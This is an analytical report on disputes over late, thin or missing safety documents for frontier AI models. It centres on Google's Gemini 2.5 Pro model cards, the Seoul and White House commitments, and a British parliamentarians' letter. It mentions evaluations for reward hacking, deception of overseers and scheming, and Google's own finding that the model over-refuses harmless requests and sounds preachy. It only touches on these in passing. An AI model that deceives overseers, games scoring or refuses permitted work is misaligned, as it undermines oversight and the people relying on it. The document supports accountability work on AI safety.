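# Public and Political Pressure over Late or Missing AI Safety Documents

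## What safety documents did AI companies promise, and when is one late?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety documents that describe what a model can do, which dangers the company tested for and what the tests showed. Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others have promised governments that they will publish this kind of information. Since early 2025, critics have accused these four companies of falling short by publishing a document weeks after releasing the model, publishing one with little in it, or publishing none.

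The best-known dispute began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Reporters asked where the report was, campaigners organised a protest, and in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust. In 2026 members of the US Congress also demanded internal records. How justified the complaints were depends on the exact wording of the promises, which is looser than much of the coverage suggests.

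### The documents and their readers

The oldest kind is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each machine-learning model with a one- or two-page record, like the datasheet supplied with an electronic component. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. Their template covers the model's version, the uses its developer intended and those it advises against, the data and measures used in testing, the results, and any ethical concerns. The researchers worried mostly about bias. One of their two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs, and the template calls for separate results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, since errors may fall more heavily on some people.

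Mitchell and colleagues also listed the intended readers. Software developers would consult a card when building on a model, organisations when deciding whether to adopt one, and policymakers when trying to learn how a system may fail. People affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy.

A system card covers the model together with the product and safeguards around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the reasoning that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, and so treats a description of the model alone as insufficient. In practice, the label depends mostly on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards, and reporters use the two names interchangeably.

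These documents are now much longer than two pages. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), OpenAI's document for GPT-5 covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations, and tests for biological risk, cyberattack and deception. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 gives more detail on the risks of models that act on their own and on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring to score well.

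A safety framework is a standing company-wide policy, revised from time to time, that sets out in advance which capabilities would count as dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Most contain capability thresholds, a schedule for testing, protections against theft of the model, and conditions under which the company would halt deployment. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

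A framework contains the thresholds, and the card for each new model reports where that model stands against them. Without the card, an outsider cannot tell whether the company applied its own policy. *New voluntary commitments*, a forum post from when companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, complained that people paid "almost no attention" to what was in the existing frameworks or whether companies followed them.

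### The wording of the promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Critics rely on the sixth commitment in the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

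The commitment gives no date or interval. The text's introduction comes closest, describing a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and counting the publication of test results as part of that duty. A critic can fairly read "before" as covering the results too, though a company can answer that the word applies only to making products safe and that the numbered commitment doesn't mention timing.

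A second weakness is scope. The July 2023 text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a strong model that was less powerful than a rival's best without having to publish a report. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. It is unclear whether the first seven adopted the wider version.

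Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them separately judged sixteen signatories on each indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, about 76%, and the team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. On average the companies met 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them, but even OpenAI missed the indicators for reporting limitations and appropriate uses.

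A low score may mean only that a company did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for seven of the eight commitments, but not for the sixth, which they read as the only one in which companies promised to make the information public. They also note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor any of the eight.

The Seoul commitments came ten months after the first White House round. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's opening-day press release, dates the AI Seoul Summit to 21 and 22 May 2024 and lists Google DeepMind among the sixteen companies that signed. Later coverage often gives the wrong month. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* for Fortune, both put the summit in February 2024. The only February date on the UK government's web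 page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is 7 February 2025, when the government added new signatories.

The argument is mostly about two of the eight numbered paragraphs in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), quoted here from the copy of the government's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Paragraph I commits companies to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems", and to do so "before deploying that model or system". They should also consider results from outside evaluators, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits them to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

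Paragraph I therefore sets when a company must test, but not when it must publish. In paragraph VII, companies promise "public transparency" on how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. The phrase "publicly report", which both TIME and Nolan quote, comes from a list of best practices in the preamble, where it refers to capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. None of these passages sets a deadline for a report on a model. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, the group behind the British letter, accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I but of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII.

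The Seoul text sets one deadline, which both sides accepted in advance. Companies were to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025, so a framework published after that is late. In the March 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, seven signatories had still published no framework, among them Mistral AI, NVIDIA and Zhipu AI. By METR's December 2025 count, NVIDIA had published one and the other six had not.

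### Missing, late and thin documents

The promises don't define when a model card is late. The obvious standard is the day the public can first use the model. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to accompany releases, and some companies already do this. OpenAI, for example, published its report on GPT-5 the day the model came out. Companies sometimes label a model "experimental" or "preview", collect feedback from users and count only the finished product as a release. That is reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but much harder to defend once anyone with a free account can use the model, because people can then rely on it or misuse it whatever its label. For this reason, the British letter asked Google to define release as the point when the public gets access.

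By that measure, a document is missing if the public can use the model and the developer has published nothing. When TIME wrote about the letter at the end of August 2025, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, a model it had launched in July. A document is late if it appears after the model does. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the system card 22 days later. Publishing late does not undo the harm, because people have already been using the product for weeks while outsiders could not check the company's claims.

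A thin document is harder to identify, because someone has to read it and know what ought to be there. The contents list in the White House commitment gives a minimum. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, describes a common pattern in which the safety section warns that the model "may generate harmful content" but gives no test method, no observed failures and no conditions under which the safeguards break down. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives a rough measure of how often safety information is missing. Across 100 model cards, technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than 50% of the time. That sample extends well beyond the leading developers, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

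Even a long document can mislead if the developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a checklist for such problems. It covers whether the results come from an earlier version, whether the developer ran evaluations it never reported, and which audiences saw the results at which stage.

### Who complains, and what they get

Journalists can publicize a problem, and they can question a press office and report that nobody answered. Researchers can read a card closely and notice which tests are missing. Current and former employees know things outsiders can only guess at, such as what the company tested and when it meant to publish, but they may suffer for speaking out. Campaigners can turn a technical complaint into a protest or an open letter. PauseAI announced its biggest demonstration to date, planned for June 2025, over Gemini 2.5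 Pro.

Legislators can ask formal questions and threaten regulation, but an open letter from members of a parliament doesn't legally require a company to do anything. Legal complaints must be based on a law, and the White House and Seoul promises were voluntary. PauseAI itself describes the Seoul commitments as "not enforced in any jurisdiction". That partly changed in January 2026, when California's SB 53 made some safety documents compulsory for large developers.

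Companies have responded to such complaints in five broad ways, listed in the table below from most to least useful to the public. The examples illustrate each type of response and are not evidence that critics caused it.

| Outcome | What the public can read afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new document | A card or framework where there was none | OpenAI's system card for Deep Research, 22 days after launch (TIME) |
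| A fuller document | More detail in an existing card | Google's 17-page update on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 (TIME) |
| Information given only to reporters | A news story; the company's document stays the same | Google DeepMind naming outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro to TIME |
| An argument that no document was due | The company's reasons | OpenAI calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" (Nolan) |
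| No answer | Nothing | Google on whether government bodies had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025 |

The order is approximate. An expanded old card can be more useful than a thin new one. Information given to a reporter is better than silence, but it tends to lack methods and results, and a developer deciding whether to build on the model may never see it. Arguing that no document was due gives the public no safety information, but it commits the company to a reading of its promise that critics can test. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, and the scope clauses in the White House and Seoul texts leave room for that kind of argument.

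### Whether the criticism made the difference

Once a document appears, critics are inclined to take the credit. Three checks help in deciding whether they deserve it.

The first is the order of events. Criticism cannot have prompted a document that was already published. A short gap between a specific complaint and publication suggests that the complaint had an effect, particularly if the company supplies the item critics had said was missing. But timing alone proves little, because a company that always publishes three weeks after launch will always appear to be giving in to whoever complained in the second week.

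*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) criticised Google in Fortune on 9 April 2025, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Google had already told Fortune on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", which weakens the case that the article prompted publication. But Google was answering a reporter's enquiry, so the statement cannot show that it had planned the report before the scrutiny began. Better evidence of an earlier plan would be a published schedule, a consistent habit with earlier models, or a dated statement from before anyone had asked.

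The remaining check is the company's own explanation of its decision. An admission that outside criticism changed the decision is strong evidence, because companies have little to gain from making one. A denial, or a general assurance like Google DeepMind's in August 2025 that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", is almost no evidence either way, because a company that had given way under pressure would probably say the same.

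The people who could settle the matter are mostly inside the companies, and outsiders seldom get to question them, though a researcher in a neighbouring field has done so. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that ranks technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents and interviewed stakeholders, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had given social movements information they could use, which is a more modest finding than that it had changed the companies.

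## Did press criticism make Google document Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Press criticism probably led Google to publish its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner. There is less reason to think it sped up the two later documents, which included results from dangerous-capability tests, because Google had announced both before experts complained that the first lacked detail.

### Three weeks without a card

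Google released the model on 25 March 2025, and the first criticism came within days from Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy. Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety", and argued that Google had put the model within the scope of the White House commitments by calling it state of the art. The newsletter's larger concern was that nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had run any safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and a better model might carry the same risk. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment by the time the piece was published.

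The following week, on 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune, in the same statement that described a report as "forthcoming", that the company had tested the model before release. The tests included development evaluations and assurance evaluations, the latter run by Google staff outside the team that builds the model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was "experimental", an explanation TIME later recounted. She said Google releases such a model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it, then publishes a card at the production launch describing the safety tests it has already run.

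Two facts weaken this defence. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, so the release was hardly limited. The model also stayed the same when its label changed from "experimental" to "preview". Google Cloud's documentation dates the experimental version on that platform to 28 March and the public preview to 9 April, and both carry the same version stamp, "03-25". In a footnote to the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explained that the model it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The card Google eventually published therefore described the model that people had been using since March.

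Fortune ran its article on 9 April, the day the preview began. Besides the promises that Transformer had cited, Nolan and Kahn cited the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, under which companies say they will publicly report their advanced systems' capabilities and limitations. They also asked whether the UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, but the spokesperson's statement didn't address the question. Google had given the UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

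### What each version added

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME describes it as eight pages long, while Fortune describes the same file as six. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, which matches TIME's count. Fortune presumably left out the cover and the last page, which holds only the end of a list of precautions.

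Google expanded the card on 28 April and published a technical report on the whole model family in June. The table compares the three documents on the two points critics cared about most.

| Document | Dangerous-capability tests | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, 16 April | One line, no results | No mention |
| Expanded card, 28 April (as it stood on 9 May) | Results in four areas, with an early warning for cyberattack | A mention, without names or findings |
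| Technical report, June | Updated results and more on methods | A summary of findings, without names |

The safety results in the first card concern everyday content. Google compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported, for example, that the new model broke the company's content rules 3.6% less often in text. It said the main safety limitations were refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy". Google also listed tests under its safety framework among its types of evaluation, but did not report the results.

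The results appeared twelve days later. Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels" for four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; the automation of AI research; and models that deceive their overseers. Below each level is an alert threshold, meant to give the company early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for one of the two cyberattack levels. A model reaches that level if it makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought it possible that a revision in the next few months would do so, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its precautions. The public had been using the model for 34 days without being able to read that it had passed an alert threshold.

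TIME's figure of 17 pages is the length of the whole expanded card, and the 9 May edition also has 17 numbered pages. The first seven largely repeat the original, and the other ten contain the new material. The new pages are detailed enough for readers to see what is missing. Google wrote that both its own staff and external testers assessed weapons risks, but that it was reporting only the internal work. It also said it had not run an open-ended assessment of chemical risks itself, though its external testers did cover chemistry. Google therefore published multiple-choice scores on chemical weapons but not the fuller assessment.

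Google's figures for the same March model also changed between editions. The drop in text violations went from 3.6% to 7.0%, and the drop in violations involving images went from 4.2% to 0.8%. Google said it had improved its tests and that the new figures weren't comparable with the old ones. In May, Google recalculated the model's average score on AI research as 0.73, where 1 is a good human-written solution. A few pages later, the same card still listed average performance as "roughly 10-30%" of a human expert's, apparently an older figure that nobody had corrected. Outsiders could spot this discrepancy only because Google had published both figures.

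Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report came out in June, with about a dozen pages on these tests. On a benchmark of hacking skills, the newer version solved six of the twelve hardest challenges, up from four for the March version. Google rates these challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The report also describes external testing, for which Google paid groups from civil society and business to test the model for several weeks with their own methods and let them switch off its safety filters. In one exercise, specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers planning a defined mission. They found the model's information often accurate but its steps too general to enable a real attacker. Another group judged the model's capacity for scheming similar to that of other models.

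Google still didn't name any of these groups, and it acknowledged that they hadn't tested the final version. Their findings concern a preview that *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced on 6 May, six weeks after the public first got the model. In July the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a comparison of AI companies. Part of it, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed and gave Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus its "high" rating.

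### The experts' complaints about the April card

The harshest criticism came the day after the first card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and worrisome. Bankston said results might be missing because Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or Google might have finished the tests and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model's full release.

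Google ruled out the second explanation on 28 April by publishing results while the model was still a preview. The first is harder to dismiss. The spokesperson's list of pre-release tests on 2 April didn't include tests under the safety framework. Google did include them in a list of evaluations in the April card, which it introduced by writing that a range of evaluations took place "prior to release". The May edition drops those words and puts the framework tests in a separate section, where Google explains that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. That is an argument for releasing a model before testing it fully. This doesn't prove that Google ran the dangerous-capability tests after 25 March, because it gave no dates for them, and the change of wording may have been ordinary editing. But Bankston's suspicion was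 reasonable, and Google could have settled the question by giving the dates.

Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family". Developers often adapt a model for a particular job, such as coding, and the adapted version can behave quite differently from the original. He warned that such versions might get no safety results of their own under the plan.

Two other experts, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, complained mainly about how little the model card contained, according to TechCrunch interviews that Gülen (2025) relayed in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, so they had some reason to doubt its promise to publish more.

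### Two models that drew less attention

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model from the previous generation, is a test of whether Google was already following the rule Doshi described. Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2025), a page from a company that sells AI security testing, dates the model's general availability to 5 February 2025. By Doshi's account, its model card was due around then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index, dates the card to 15 April, almost ten weeks later and one day before the card for 2.5 Pro. That is the date of the latest update, so an earlier version may have existed. Transformer, Fortune and TIME didn't mention 2.0 Flash in their coverage of 2.5 Pro.

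Complaints about 2.0 Flash had less basis, because the White House commitments cover only models that move past the existing frontier. That argument doesn't work for the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which has no card in the index. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". If a company documents models only once they stop being experimental, it can leave a model undocumented indefinitely by continuing to label it experimental.

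Google had also announced Gemini 2.5 Flash by 18 April, when Gülen reported that its model card was "coming soon". Its safety results were public by about 29 April. According to *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, the model produced 4.1% more unsafe text than its predecessor and 9.6% more unsafe responses to images. The entry also mentions Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13.

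The attention therefore came after publication, and because the company had been candid. This gives developers a reason to publish less, which critics seldom consider. In the June report, Google compared both Flash models with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. 2.5 Flash looks like an improvement, with 8.2% fewer text violations than 1.5 Flash. Readers will see that it did worse than 2.0 Flash only if they check that model's column, which shows a 12.7% reduction. Google also wrote that it had done no external safety testing on any Flash model.

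### How much credit the critics deserve

Press criticism may have contributed to the publication of the model card on 16 April, almost three weeks after Transformer's complaint and one week after Fortune's. The card's benchmark results date from March, and Google says it ran the safety tests before the release. Google could therefore have published most of the card on launch day, which makes it plausible that pressure affected the timing.

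The main rival explanation is that the card was due anyway. Gülen reports that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and the preview had begun on 9 April. A card a week later would fit a loose reading of that policy. It fits Doshi's version of the policy less well. If "production launch" meant general availability, Google published about two months early, since The Decoder, in *Google rolls out modest improvements to Gemini 2.5 Pro*, still described the model as a preview when Google updated it in June. The record of 2.0 Flash also doesn't suggest that Google usually published promptly.

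The best evidence that criticism influenced Google is that three model cards appeared within a week. The index dates the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 10 April and the card for 2.0 Flash to 15 April, and Google published the one for 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Two of the three were for models from the previous generation, so Google seems to have been clearing a backlog that had become embarrassing. Fortune's article probably did not start this work, because it appeared only a day before the date on the first card, and a card takes longer than a day to write and approve. The work could have started in response to earlier criticism or as an internal project that nobody outside Google knew about.

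Before the expansion of 28 April, Google had already promised in the first card that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Bankston, Wildeford and Woodside criticised the card after that promise, so they can't have prompted it, although their criticism may have made it harder for Google to delay the report. The earlier complaints may have prompted the promise. But if the capability tests were still running when Google released the model, as Bankston suspected, the results may have appeared in late April because that was when they were ready.

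The June report is the document least attributable to press criticism. Google had also said in the first card that it would publish the report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and the report appeared at roughly that time. Its section on external testing follows a practice that Google traces to its Gemini 1.5 report.

Google never gave criticism as a reason for any of this. In April, its spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". In the May edition of the card, Google wrote that it prioritised sharing results promptly, but did not mention complaints that it had been slow. In its *Gemini 2.5* blog post that month, Google pointed readers to the updated card and announced a delay to the wider release of Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode, for more safety evaluations and expert advice. That was closer to what critics had wanted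 in March, but Google's stated reason was that the new mode was "defining the frontier".

It is more certain that the critics got Google to state its positions publicly. Doshi's definition of an experimental release and the once-per-family policy both became public because of the dispute. The parliamentarians' letter, which Nolan and TIME covered in August, then criticized the definition. Google did not answer Fortune's question about government testing in the April card, the expanded card or the June report. It answered only when TIME was preparing its story on the letter.

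## Was the British parliamentarians' accusation against Google DeepMind correct?

The parliamentarians were right on their main point. Google had promised at Seoul to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, but when the letter came out on 29 August 2025, the company had still not said whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians' wider suggestion, that Google skipped testing it had committed to do before release, is unproven, because the Seoul commitments leave companies a lot of discretion and Google has not published the dates of its tests.

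### How PauseAI UK gathered the signatures

PauseAI wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI until someone can show that it is safe. At its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, it asked only that Google keep its existing promises. The event's web page, *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), lists three demands, which PauseAI UK, the group's British branch, copied word for word into the letter two months later. The parliamentarians therefore signed demands that campaigners had already written, but they did not endorse a moratorium, which PauseAI UK left out of the letter.

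PauseAI volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign the letter. TIME, which saw it before publication, counted 60 signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63: 14 MPs, 20 peers, two bishops, and 27 members of the devolved legislatures (ten in Scotland, ten in Northern Ireland and seven in Wales). They come from more than ten parties. The best known include Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

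Parliament had not reached a finding against Google, although headlines about British lawmakers accusing the company could give that impression. The signatories acted as individuals, without a vote in either House or a committee inquiry, and PauseAI UK sent the letter. The number of signatories is evidence of political concern, but it doesn't help establish whether Google broke a promise, because people can sign an open letter without checking its claims.

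MPs had already put formal written questions to the government. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of an official written question and its answer, dates the first question to 24 June, when an MP asked whether the science secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. On 2 July Feryal Clark, a minister in the science department, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said the UK AISI was in continuing discussions with the major developers, and she welcomed Google's latest safety framework. The same day, an MP asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament, Clark repeated her answer word for word on 7 July.

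The government was better placed than anyone outside Google to judge the accusation, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and runs the UK AISI. Clark did not say whether Google was at fault.

### The charge and the demands

PauseAI UK addressed the letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. It based the main accusation on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, under which companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. It called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without that explanation a "troubling breach of trust", and also quoted the promise in paragraph I to assess risks before deployment.

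The letter's account of the facts was out of date by August. It ends with a "minimal" model card appearing "a month later", though the gap was 22 days, and leaves out the expanded card of 28 April and the technical report of June. A signatory who read only the letter would not have known that Google had since published dangerous-capability results and a summary of external testing. PauseAI's background document for the letter, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is fairer. It mentions the later reports and notes that Google never named its external testers in them or said whether governments were involved. The letter's omissions made Google look worse than it deserved, but they did not undermine the main charge.

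The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- name, for each release, the government agencies and independent groups that test it, and give the dates of their tests.

Google could have refused all three demands without breaking a promise it made at Seoul. AGORA's copy of the text sets no deadline for model reports, leaves "deploying" undefined, and doesn't ask for testers' names or test dates. The demands are better understood as proposals for closing gaps that had let the company argue it was compliant.

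The definition of "deployment" matters most because the other promises depend on it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was only an experiment in March, Google had until the finished version came out in June to complete its assessment. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, told TIME that this was like a carmaker releasing a vehicle and asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison exaggerates the danger of this model, which Google later found to be below all its critical capability levels, but Croft was right to object to releasing a model before completing its assessment.

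### Paragraph I: what Google tested before release

Google did assess some risks before it released the model. Besides its development and assurance tests, Google reported in its first card that specialist teams had tried to provoke harmful output. It also reported that DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. If "assess the risks" means any serious assessment, Google met the promise.

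The accusation is harder to judge for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, which were the main subject of the Seoul commitments. Companies promised in Seoul to "assess the risks". PauseAI UK paraphrased this in the letter as "conducting safety tests", which is a stricter duty because a company can assess a new model partly by reasoning from tests on an older one, as Google did with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

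If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore tests at regular intervals and whenever there is an exceptional jump in capabilities, rather than running every test on every model.

When Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, the only tests it repeated were some of those for cyberattacks, because the March version had passed an alert threshold in that area. The May version solved 13 of 28 medium-difficulty challenges, up from 11, and the same four of the 12 hard ones. For weapons, AI research and deception, Google relied on the March version's results.

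This is a sensible way to use limited testing time if each model is only a little more capable than the last. That is doubtful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had advertised as ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google has not said whether it counted the model as an exceptional jump, which under its own rule would have required new tests. The results give some support to both sides. The model stayed below every critical level, as Google had predicted from Gemini 2.0. But it passed an alert threshold, and if the tests came after 25 March, Google did not know that when it opened the model to the public.

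The promise about outside evaluators is even looser. Companies need to consider outside results only "as appropriate", so a company could decide that no outside evaluation was appropriate and still comply. The promise suggests a company's home government as one possible evaluator, but it is unclear whether the UK was Google's home government. AGORA's copy of the text defines the term as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, and lists the signatory as "Google", which is based in California. The UK government's press release instead listed Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If the signatory was Google, its home government is the American one, and the UK AISI is only one possible evaluator among many.

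British ministers have not treated early access as an obligation either. In an October 2025 written answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by then.

PauseAI itself accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I. That wording was fair, because there is no proof that Google broke the paragraph as written.

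### Paragraph VIII: whether Google explained the role of governments

Paragraph VIII is stricter. Its words "how, if at all" also cover the case where a government played no part, and a company should then say so. Silence does not satisfy the paragraph, whether or not a government was involved.

Google did not address this point from March until late August, although reporters asked about it in April. The June report's account of outside testing partly meets the paragraph, but Google did not mention any government testing of this model in that report.

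Google's best textual defence is that paragraph VIII refers to "models and systems" in general, so it could argue that the paragraph calls for a general account of how it works with outsiders, not one for each model. It had given something of the kind in a report on the G7 code of conduct, which the OECD published. Google wrote there that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a critical capability level. But in that sentence Google described only what it might do, not whether governments had a part in outside testing.

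Another defence, though a strained one, is that the paragraph doesn't specify to whom the company must explain. The heading above it refers to transparency towards "external actors, including governments", and the British government presumably knew what its own institute had received. But the paragraph lists the public among the external actors, and in paragraph VII companies promise "public transparency" on the earlier paragraphs, including the one on outside evaluations.

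Confidentiality is a more serious consideration, since paragraph VII exempts sensitive information. The British government also keeps some details of testing secret. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan declined to tell an MP which companies' models the institute had received before release, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". That leaves only the company to tell the public. Google evidently did not consider the facts about Gemini 2.5 Pro too sensitive to reveal, because it revealed them when TIME asked about the letter.

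### What Google told TIME

Google denied the letter's accusation. "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a DeepMind spokesperson told TIME. The spokesperson added that the company's models undergo rigorous checks during development, including by the UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google gave Fortune's Nolan the same statement and said it stood by its testing and reporting.

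Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AISI and with outside experts, which it had not previously published. The experts included Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), Dreadnode (a company that works on AI and hacking) and a group called Vaultis. But the UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March.

That last detail seems inconsistent with the official statement, since most readers would take a check during development to mean a check before release. Google could reconcile the two by pointing out that development continued after March. It released updated versions in May and June, and the UK AISI may have tested one of those before its release. But any government testing came too late to inform the decision to release the March version.

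The disclosure proved the critics partly right. The signatories had complained that they couldn't tell whether the UK AISI was involved. It was, but it received the model only after the public did. Google did not tell TIME what the institute tested, how long it had, or whether its findings changed anything. TIME's report also leaves unclear whether the three named groups had the model before release.

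The information was also split between two sources. The June report described what external testers found but didn't name them, and TIME published names without the findings. Apollo Research may be the group that assessed scheming in the June report, since it specialises in that, but Google hasn't confirmed it. A business deciding whether to build on Gemini would probably look at the model card, which didn't mention the UK AISI on the day of the letter. Google had answered a reporter's question, which is a poor substitute for the explanation it promised at Seoul.

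### Zach Stein-Perlman's objections

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, was among the letter's sharpest critics, though he also wanted the companies to be more open. He wrote online that he did not feel good about the critique or what it implicitly asked for, and gave three reasons.

He doubted that Google had broken any commitment. He pointed out that neither the White House commitment nor the promise quoted in TIME's article, to "publicly report" what models can do, has a deadline. But he said Google might have broken the promise to assess risks before deployment, depending on how one reads it and on facts he could not recall.

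He was right about the deadline, but his objection applied more to the news coverage than to the letter. PauseAI UK did not quote the phrase "publicly report". Another participant replied by pointing him to PauseAI's background document and to paragraph VIII, where the complaint was that Google had not answered a question. The same participant cited TIME's report that the UK AISI had not received the model before release, and argued that the letter understated Google's failure.

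That participant also thought it was a fairly safe bet that no other outside evaluator had received the model before release. This is plausible but less certain than the participant suggested, because the external findings that Google published in June concern the May version, and Google has not said when any outside group first got access.

Another reply concerns the missing deadline. When a company promises to tell the public about its models, people naturally assume it will do so while the information is still useful, which would normally mean at release. A company that later relies on the literal wording is exploiting an assumption it allowed people to make. If Google had wanted more time, it could have said in advance that it would publish within two months, or that it would test its strongest model every few months instead of testing each one. This is a good argument about honesty,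 though it does not change what the text requires. Google did explain its schedule of regular testing in the expanded card, but only after the dispute had begun.

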